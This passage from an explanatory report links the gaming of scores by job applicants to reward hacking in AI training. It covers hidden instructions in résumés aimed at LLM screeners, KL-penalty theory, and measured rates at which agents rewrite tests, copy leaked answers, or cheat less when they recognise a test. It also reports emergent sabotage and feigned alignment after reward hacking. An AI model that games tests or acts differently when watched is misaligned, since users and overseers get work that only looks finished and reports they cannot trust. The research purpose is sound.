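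The bank in the earlier examples could lend to everyone who reached its threshold, so one applicant's gaming didn't directly deprive another of a loan. An employer with five interview slots has to turn someone away for each person who moves into the top five. A candidate in sixth place can take a stronger candidate's slot by moving up just one place. Baxi and colleagues therefore warn that weaker candidates can displace stronger ones near the cut-off, even though both models usually put more experienced candidates first.

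They describe this as occasional, but one of their results looks much worse. With DeepSeek-V3.2, less experienced candidates who added an instruction rose 6.5 places on average. The less experienced half can't have started lower than 8th on average, so these candidates must have finished at an average of 1.5 or better, ahead of almost all the more experienced candidates.

The experiment covers one job, one set of instructions to the model and two language models, neither of which is among today's strongest. It also tested hidden praise and hidden instructions, while most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found consisted of keywords. Real applicants who hide text probably seldom compete with each other. If 1 per cent of applicants do it, about nine in ten pools of ten applicants include no one who does.

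### Cover letters that no longer show effort

Applicants can also make a feature less informative without hiding or inventing anything, for instance by asking an AI system to write a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with brief written proposals. Their data cover about 61,000 programming jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the job.

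Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Workers spent a minute and a half, on average, reading the advertisement and writing the proposal. Those who spent longer got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

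An employer can infer something about an applicant's ability from a tailored proposal, even if the text contains little information about it, because writing one takes effort, and able workers find that effort easier or more worthwhile. Economists call this a *costly signal*, an idea Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain why employers value education.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. The AI-written proposals that workers spent longer on scored lower. By 2024, proposal scores no longer predicted who would finish a job well, and a score one standard deviation higher was worth only $15 to employers. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers can't see that time.

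These results cover only hired workers, with just 1,659 in the later period. Employers may have hired some people with weak proposals for other good reasons, which would make proposals look less informative than they were. But this problem also existed before ChatGPT, when proposals did predict success.

To estimate how this affects who gets work, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile, so they lost out when employers had little except price to judge them by. Average wages fell by 5 per cent.

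Those figures are for a complete loss of the signal, but the real change was smaller. Employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight, and the share of jobs that workers completed was 99 per cent of its earlier level. However, the completion rate is weak evidence that employers were still choosing well, because AI systems may have helped less able workers finish their jobs.

### Language models that prefer AI-written text

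AI-written text may have an extra advantage when a language model does the screening. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were common. Several language models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose which was stronger.

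After adjusting for measurable differences in writing, such as length and tone, Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would choose its own summary 91 per cent of the time and the human one 9 per cent, a lead of 82 percentage points. Across five large models, this lead ranged from 67 to 82 points.

A model might reasonably prefer its own summary if that summary is better written, and statistical adjustments may not capture everything that makes writing good. Xu and colleagues therefore asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models they checked this way tended to choose their own summaries even when people thought the human-written one was better.

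Applicants may not need to guess which model an employer uses. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and when Xu and colleagues used people's judgements of quality, no model showed a statistically clear preference for its own text over another model's. The advantage therefore seems to go mostly to AI-written text in general, at least with these fairly old models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that AI-polished prose and layout changes were among the things that made screening results least stable, although they left the candidate's competence the same.

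Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten résumés, two versions for each of five people. The AI-written versions were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. This advantage, too, is relative to other applicants, so it would disappear if everyone's summary were AI-written.

Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI system had written the text reduced GPT-4o's lead from 82 to 61 points and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside GPT-4o reduced its lead to 30. But replacing the small models with coin tosses would have reduced it to 41, so some of this improvement may come from making the choice more random. The study didn't test whether the panel could still recognise the better-qualified candidates.

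### Guessing what an AI system wants

People also describe themselves differently when they expect an AI system to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody mentioned an assessment, 5.60 when participants expected a person to assess them, and 5.85 when they expected an AI system to do it.

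Similar differences appeared when more was at stake. In another study, 1,789 people applied to join a pool of research participants by ranking eight of their own traits. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked analytical traits higher than those who expected a person. The researchers also advertised a real event-planning job on Upwork, another website for freelancers, and asked applicants whether they were more intuitive or analytical. Answers averaged 4.41 for an AI assessor and 4.02 for a human one, but the researchers couldn't guarantee that the two groups of applicants were alike.

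These shifts are small, but they can matter near a cut-off. In the study with the 7-point scale, participants answered twice, at least four days apart. If an employer required a score above 6, then 27 per cent of participants would qualify only when they expected an AI assessor. Goergen and colleagues chose that cut-off as an example, but found similar patterns with others. Some of the 27 per cent might have changed their answer the second time anyway, so the figure probably overstates the effect of the AI assessor.

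Nobody had told participants what the AI system rewarded, but most assumed it rewarded analysis more than intuition. When the researchers asked them to think of reasons why that assumption might be wrong, the difference in their behavior between AI and human assessment disappeared. An employer that keeps its scoring rule secret may therefore still change how applicants behave. Applicants' guesses also tend to go in the same direction, as people's mistakes did in the college-admissions experiment.

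Goergen and colleagues point out that laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require employers to tell applicants about AI assessment, so more applicants will know when it is used. Telling participants that a person would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it. None of the studies followed people into a job, so they can't show whether employers end up with worse staff.

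### How employers responded

The best evidence on employers also comes from Freelancer.com. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications from the three months before the website introduced its writing tool and the five months after. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The paper measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job advertisement.

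Workers who had previously sent generic letters gained most from the tool, so letters became less useful for telling workers apart. Employers noticed quickly, and the link between tailored letters and replies weakened by 52 per cent, starting in the first month. It weakened by about half among employers who had recently hired on the site and by just over a quarter among others.

Workers who didn't use the tool also lost out. The link between tailoring and replies weakened by 36 per cent for their letters, because other applicants were using the tool and employers couldn't reliably tell which letters had taken effort.

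Employers paid more attention to work history instead. A worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews, became 22 per cent more strongly linked to getting a reply. Its link with job offers hardly changed, so employers seem to have used reputation mainly to decide whom to talk to. A reputation is harder to game than a letter because it takes many finished jobs to build, but newcomers don't have one. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for a letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics in their model explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability that letters used to reveal.

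Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the overall hiring rate fell by only 1.5 per cent but different people got the work. Five months may also be too short to see the full effect.

Employers can use software to detect hidden text, and hireEZ has built both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors into its products. Baxi and colleagues recommend that employers rely less on what applicants say about themselves and have people review borderline cases, but they didn't test either measure. Hidden-text detectors can't help with AI-written cover letters, because applicants submit that text openly.

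Employers could instead test the skill itself with a work sample, or hold structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by the same standard. None of these studies tests whether either method holds up better now that applicants use AI systems. A supervised work sample seems the safest choice, because the candidate has to do the kind of work the employer needs. An unsupervised one, such as a take-home programming task, has much the same weakness as a cover letter, since an AI system can often do it. Interview questions about how a candidate likes to work may invite the same adjustments that Goergen and colleagues observed, so asking her to solve a problem on the spot is probably more informative.

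## How far the theory of gaming describes AI training

A job applicant rewrites her résumé when she expects the better score to be worth the trouble. AI developers build a similar trade-off into training with the penalty for drift from a reference model, which is often the system as it was before this stage of training. Without the penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the system might exploit the reward model's errors. The two objectives have the same form:

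applicant: score − manipulation cost

AI training: average reward − β × drift

Some versions of strategic classification, such as the one in *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), include an adjustable weight that balances the two terms, as β does.

### The penalty as a manipulation cost

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer y to some question, and p(y) the probability after training. Drift is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained system's answers, a quantity called the KL divergence. Training then maximises

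sum over y of p(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of p(y) × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where r(y) is the reward. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help. Making y slightly more likely adds r(y) − β[ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] per unit of probability, so this must be the same number for every answer. Rearranging gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out the derivation in full. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. The result is the same whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from an automatic checker, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), although many training methods only approximate this objective.

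Suppose a coding agent faces a task it can't solve, and at the start of training it rewrites the tests once in 1,000 attempts. Rewriting the tests earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

| Penalty weight β | Share of attempts that rewrite the tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A system that always rewrote the tests would have a drift of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the penalty, which is its manipulation cost, would be 6.9β. As with the bank's applicants, gaming is worthwhile only if this is less than 1, which here means a β below about 0.145. An applicant who always chose the best response would switch from never gaming to always gaming at that point. The trained system changes more gradually, and at 0.145 it rewrites the tests in half of its attempts. As β approaches zero, only the answers with the highest reward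 remain.

The formula gives more reassuring results for tasks that the agent can solve. Suppose the starting model finds an honest fix in 10 per cent of attempts and rewrites the tests in 0.1 per cent. Both earn a reward of 1, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and honest fixes stay 100 times as common however weak the penalty is. But if the hack earns more than honest work, it becomes relatively more common. For example, if a reward model scores flattering answers half a point higher than accurate ones, a β of 0.1 makes the odds of flattery over accuracy 148 times as high as in the starting model.

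The penalty depends on how unusual an answer was for the starting model, not on whether the answer is gaming. A clever honest solution that the starting model found once in 1,000 attempts receives the same penalty as the rewritten test. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this. Without a penalty, a model trained on programming tasks learned to write a fake test that always passed. Under one prompt, 49.8 per cent of its responses paired a wrong solution with such a test. A heavy enough penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy then stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

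Lighter penalties may not reduce reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to score well with an AI judge, using penalty weights (β) from 0 to 0.1, and evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The two results are compatible because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

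### When only some qualities earn a reward

The basic theory of strategic classification assumes that nothing people do makes them better qualified. Developers train a system to improve it, so economists' work on employees who divide their effort between several tasks describes AI training better.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure part of the work. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Suppose the scores measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly, and nothing measures the teaching of reasoning. The best bonus for each unit of basic-skills teaching is then

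B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of basic skills and of reasoning. The fraction, which comes from how tiring the teacher finds each combination of tasks, is the amount of reasoning that one more unit of basic skills displaces. If both are equally valuable and one displaces the other unit for unit, the best bonus is zero. If teaching basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, the fraction is negative, and the bonus should exceed the full value of the basic skills.

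Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a more extreme result for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and helpful, and the job is worthless without some care. If time spent on either is equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality will lead the builder to focus only on finishing on time, so the owner should pay a fixed sum. A fixed sum works because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

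*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI. The system divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the reward covers. It behaves as if a share λ of its motive came from the reward and the rest from the developer's goals.

For example, suppose a coding agent's programs have two equally valuable qualities, passing the tests and being easy to maintain, and only the first earns a reward. Let λ be one half, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. If e is the share of effort that goes to passing the tests, the agent maximises

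½√e + ½(√e + √(1 − e)) = √e + ½√(1 − e).

The maximum is at e = 0.8, where √e is twice √(1 − e). An even split would produce a total value of √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41. The 80/20 split produces √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34, about 5 per cent less.

| Share of the motive that comes from the reward (λ) | Effort spent on passing the tests | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.414 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.412 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.342 |
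| 0.9 | 99% | 1.095 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.000 |

Wang and Huang's *distortion index* compares the weight that a quality has in the system's behaviour with the weight it has for the developer. For a quality that earns a reward,

D = λ × (reward weight ÷ developer's weight) + (1 − λ),

and for any other quality D is 1 − λ. In the example it is 1 for passing the tests and 0.5 for maintainability. An employer can rarely look inside a performance measure this way, but a developer can compute how a reward model's score responds to each quality, and so estimate the index before releasing the system. If people who compare answers give too much weight to agreeable ones, for instance, the index for pleasing the user will be high, and the model predicts flattery.

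The index D is useful only for comparing qualities, because they compete for the same effort. Wang and Huang also claim that a system spends too much effort on a rewarded quality if D is above 1 and too little if D is below 1, but the example contradicts this. If the reward weight on passing the tests falls from 1 to 0.9, D is 0.95, yet the agent still spends 78 per cent of its effort on the tests, far more than the ideal 50.

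### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug". They derive this from assumptions they think no alignment researcher could deny, including that good work has several qualities and that no evaluation covers them all.

The proof also makes a less obvious assumption, that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted blend of the reward and the developer's goals. If the reward adds weight to some qualities and not others, it follows almost immediately that effort shifts towards the qualities with added weight. How far it shifts depends on λ, which only experiments can measure. When λ is 0.1, the loss in the example is about 0.1 per cent.

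The example also assumes that each quality takes separate effort, but the same effort can improve more than one. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom, an hour of study raised both test and homework scores. Similarly, an agent that finds the underlying fault in a program may produce a fix that both passes the tests and is easy to maintain. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap weakens the distortion, but argue that some distortion remains unless the overlap is perfect.

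The theorem compares the trained system with an ideal one that has the same total effort to spend. If training also doubled the agent's effective effort, the 80 to 20 split would be worth 1.90, above the 1.41 that an even split produced before, so the developer would benefit from training even with a lopsided reward. Skalse and colleagues count something as reward hacking only if true performance falls. The theorem makes the weaker claim that the system falls short of an ideal.

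A second theorem concerns agents that use many software tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100 tools. Wang and Huang infer that hacking becomes more severe without limit as tools are added, but this depends on how the reward changes as coverage falls. The next table extends the coding example to many equally valuable qualities, with λ still at one half.

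| Share of qualities that earn a reward | Value lost if each keeps the same reward | Value lost if the same total reward falls on fewer qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 71% |

The loss shrinks in the middle column because almost nothing is left to divert effort from the developer's goals, much as under Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. It grows quickly in the last column. A single reward for passing a set of tests is probably closer to the last column, so the warning may be right in practice, but it doesn't follow from the stated assumptions.

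None of the proved results covers an agent that rewrites its tests. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system starts to benefit from making its own work harder to evaluate.

### How often current models hack their rewards

Measured rates in models from 2025 and 2026 range from zero to well over half, depending on the model and the test. Some of the highest come from tasks that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card that Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives these figures for impossible tasks:

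| Task and model | Hacked, no special instruction | Hacked, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every case, but still ignored an explicit instruction in a fifth of the programming tasks. On more ordinary tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found hacking rates from zero (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9 per cent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero).

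*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined apparently successful runs on five tests of AI agents and found that the share involving reward hacking generally rose from one model release to the next until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out. The paper presents this only as a description of results on those tests, because some tasks offered more chances to cheat than others.

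By December 2026, cheating rates differed greatly between developers' models. The safety firm Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios where an agent could fool the scoring or cross a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 per cent of the time. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

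Models seem to hack most on hard problems. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models, none from OpenAI, 20 difficult programming tasks and removed every copy of the answers from the environment. All except Claude Opus 4.8 still searched for an answer to copy, mostly on the harder tasks. This fits the formula for the penalty, in which hacking takes over where honest work earns no reward. Gui thinks the models learned the habit during training, in environments where answers had leaked. That is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models.

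Low cheating rates are harder to interpret if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time across a set of environments, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated often, adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. Some of the cheating was also easy to miss, because Fable 5.2 had described its own code inaccurately and the grader's correct verdicts at first looked like errors.

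In Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers also found internal signs, in 43 per cent of the transcripts, that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected something it did. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Models resemble people in this respect, since people also adapt to whoever they think is assessing them, like the applicants who stressed their analytical side for an AI assessor.

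### Models that find gaps in regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, put a language model in the position of the scored person. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two were based on real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes, and the rest were invented. The model read the rules and the scoring, then wrote a plan. It was not told to look for loopholes. A second model worked out what the plan would achieve, and training rewarded plans that scored well. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it before the next round.

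In one environment, an airline passenger earned points for reaching her destination cheaply. The trained model suggested booking a ticket to a more distant city and leaving at the stopover, taking only hand luggage, and keeping the booking separate from any frequent flyer account. The plan matched nine of the ten rule changes on the researchers' list for the airline case. Across the 32 real regulations, training reproduced 61 per cent of the loopholes that authorities had since closed.

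Training was not responsible for most of this. When asked for many plans, the untrained model found 54 per cent of the same loopholes. In the environments set in fictional worlds, the untrained model did better, with 61 per cent against 52. It may also have read about the real loopholes, which are all public. The study is therefore better evidence that a model told to maximise a score will propose loopholes than that training creates this tendency.

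Liu and colleagues also made the scoring penalties up to 20 times as large. The model then took longer to find its first loophole, but the total hardly changed, presumably because the model found plans that avoided the penalties. In three environments, a penalty for drifting from the starting model also made little difference. In longer runs, some later plans still contained the old trick, along with wording copied from the rule meant to stop it.

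This all happened in a simulation, where another language model decided what each plan achieved and whether it matched a known loophole. Human checkers agreed with the matching in 93 of 100 cases. Liu and colleagues see the results as evidence of how such exploitation could arise and don't claim to measure harm to real institutions.

### How trained models differ from people

A designer who scores people has to measure their manipulation costs, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya, while an AI developer chooses β and can change it between training runs. A bank can make lying riskier by checking documents more carefully, but it can't decide how much time and money an applicant spends to get an extra credit card.

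The penalty in AI training is only a number in a calculation, so nobody bears it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the burden of the worker's effort reduces the total benefit that employer and worker share, so a scheme that makes people work hard to improve a measurement is wasteful even if the employer gains. A strict penalty in AI training wastes nobody's effort, but it prevents useful learning.

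Training also involves far more attempts than the loan officers' one or two per application, so even very rare hacks can turn up. If a model finds a hack once in 100,000 attempts, the hack has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 100 attempts but is almost certain to appear in a million. Training then makes the hack more common, and every copy of the finished system inherits it, whereas applicants have to pass on tips to each other. But a hack that never turns up earns no reward, so a short training run may miss hacks that the formula for the best possible policy would favour.

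Strategic classification assumes that people's aims stay the same when they respond to a rule. An applicant who opens two credit cards to get a loan has the same aims afterwards. Training, however, changes what a model tends to do, and can do so well beyond the task that earned the reward. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals and attempt sabotage, although the training had not rewarded any of these other behaviours.

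The researchers had told the model about the hacks beforehand, so the study shows that hacking can spread this way but not how often it does in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues suggest that hacking spreads because a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and applies that lesson elsewhere. People may also pick up bad habits from cheating. A bank that studies gaming can usually ignore this because it isn't responsible for its applicants' other behaviour, but an AI developer is responsible for everything its system does.

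Finally, applicants have interests of their own, so a bank can have good reason to tolerate some gaming to reduce the social burden on qualified people. As far as anyone knows, an AI developer imposes no such burden on a system by rejecting more of its answers during training. The risk falls on the system's users, who may get a less capable system if the developer is too strict and work that only looks finished if the developer is too lax.

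## Which remedies carry over to rewards and tests for AI systems

Banks, employers and teachers have several ways to limit the damage from gaming, and AI developers have a counterpart to each. The table lists five of these remedies, with the evidence on each from AI.

| Lesson from scored people | Counterpart in AI | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Don't reward features that only accompany the outcome | Reward models that ignore length, style or flattery | On both sides |
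| Allow for the response to the rule | Updating the reward model on the new system's answers | On both sides |
| Make gaming harder or less worthwhile | Penalties, early stopping, weaker selection, shorter horizons | On both sides for penalties; favourable but thin for shorter horizons |
| Hide or vary the rule | Undisclosed or reworded tests | Favourable for rewording; mostly analogy for hiding |
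| Confirm the facts | Checking answers, running code, checking proofs | On both sides for answers and code; for proofs, an argument from how checkers work |

### Reward models that ignore length and style

If a bank gives no points for diplomas, applicants have no reason to collect them for the score. Developers similarly try to build reward models that give no points for length, style or agreement with the user, but standard reward models often do. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a standard model's scores and answer length, although the model's training data contained no explicit preference for long answers.

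One approach is to name the unwanted features in advance. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains reward models whose scores should stay the same if only a feature such as length or flattery changes. But nobody can list every feature that a system might exploit, so Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, designed a reward model that doesn't need a list. CausalRM, as they call it, works in four steps:

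1. A language model converts the question and answer into a long list of numbers, which CausalRM turns into two separate lists.
2. The reward depends only on the first list, and a penalty limits how much information that list can hold.
3. A second predictor uses the other list to guess which answer people preferred. Training adjusts the split to make these guesses fail.
4. A third component rebuilds the original numbers from both lists, so information that doesn't help to predict preferences has to go into the second.

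Yang and colleagues used several reward models to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters, and counted how many final answers were correct.

| Reward model | Problems like those in training | Problems from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM did best, but GoalRM achieved most of the same improvement without separating causal from non-causal features. InfoRM limits the information used to compute the reward but has no second list for non-causal features. During training, its scores diverged sharply from the true results, which is a typical sign of reward hacking.

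It is also unclear whether CausalRM's first list contains causes. The method sorts features by whether they predict people's choices, and a feature can predict choices without making an answer better, just as diplomas predicted repayment without causing it. CausalRM still did well in a test of this weakness. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, then added it to test answers regardless of quality. This lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. They call it a test of sycophancy, but a stock opening is probably much easier to ignore than real agreement with the user's opinions.

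Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, get the causal knowledge from a language model. It lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites existing answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The researchers train the reward model to score the better version higher. Other training examples pair two answers with a question that neither addresses, and these train the reward model to treat the two as tied, however long or polished either answer is.

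On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, this method was right 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for its nearest rival. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, and a separate language model judged the new method's choice better 45 per cent of the time, the rival's better 22 per cent of the time, and the rest ties. The new method did worse than the rival on some tests of conversation. Choosing between finished answers also tests a reward model less severely than training a system against it does. And any mistake in the language model's list of good qualities becomes a mistake in the reward, as one would expect from Miller and colleagues' theorem that good incentives require causal knowledge.

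Removing one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model to maximise

reward model's score − λ × length ÷ 100,

where length is in tokens (words or pieces of words) and λ was 0, 4 or 8. As λ rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage.

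Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, such as "I think" or "but I'm not certain", and that reward models tend to treat its absence as confidence. The explanation is plausible, but a rise of 0.04 in confidence seems too small to account for a 15-point fall in accuracy. Some of the loss may come from answers that are too short.

The researchers also looked at how eight language models answered Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Among the 14,375 answers, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could in principle encourage flattery. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on flattery.

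Corrections can also overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, prefer short wrong answers to correct ones. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that had cut the correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, which are the ones compared in training, four leading reward models favoured short answers after the correction. In three of them, this preference was stronger than any preference for long or short answers they had before.

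Finding the right strength for a length correction is difficult. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested four strengths, from none to full, and used the corrected score as the reward. With no correction, the system's answers became 35 per cent shorter during training, and with the full correction they became 34 per cent longer. At the two strengths in between, they became 4 per cent shorter and 13 per cent longer. The system exploited whatever dependence on length remained in the reward, whether it favoured shorter or longer answers.

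A correction that reduces one kind of error can increase another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing length corrections often made reward models more accurate when the better answer was shorter, but less accurate when it was longer.

### Updating the reward model on the new system's answers

A bank that expects gaming designs its rule for the applicants it will meet once the rule is known. A reward model usually learns from answers that the AI system gave before training, and training then changes the system's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if a reward model can't match people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old answers may not best fit the new ones, even with unlimited ratings of the old answers.

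Developers therefore often repeat the cycle by collecting ratings of the new system's answers, refitting the reward model and training the system again. *CoRe* (2026) applies the same idea to video generation. It argues that the main problem with a fixed reward model is that it gets no feedback on the unfamiliar outputs that training produces.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this cycle with small models. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters, and its scores served as the true reward. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the system had drifted about 200 units from its starting point, on the previous section's drift measure. By the fourth round, the true reward no longer collapsed, and the gap between it and the proxy had narrowed.

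Wolf and colleagues got the best results by refitting the reward model on the ratings from every round and restarting the system from its original version each time. When they continued from the latest version instead, a system that had learned to exploit the reward model seldom recovered, even with a better reward model. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still led to some over-optimisation.

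Wolf and colleagues describe this cycle as a version of strategic classification. The usual guarantee that retraining converges doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the system. Even if the cycle does settle, the result may not be optimal. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which covers the retraining of language models, also distinguishes stability from optimality.

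Suppose a reward model slightly overrates bulleted lists, and the system trained on it soon writes only lists. Raters can then compare lists only with other lists. The reward model learns from their ratings which lists are best, but not that an ordinary paragraph would have been better, so repeated training can settle on well-made lists. Keeping the old ratings may help, because they also cover paragraphs. This could be part of why using every round's ratings worked best, although Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data.

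*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every step of training on maths problems with known answers. At each step, a simple rule-based checker picks out a response whose final answer matches the known one, and a language model rewrites that response to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests.

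| Source of the reward | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

Both systems performed much worse after training with the fixed reward model than with no training. With the Qwen model, the reward model's scores rose almost to the maximum while accuracy collapsed. Updating the reward model prevented this, but did only about half a percentage point better than using the checker alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from having a reliable checker.

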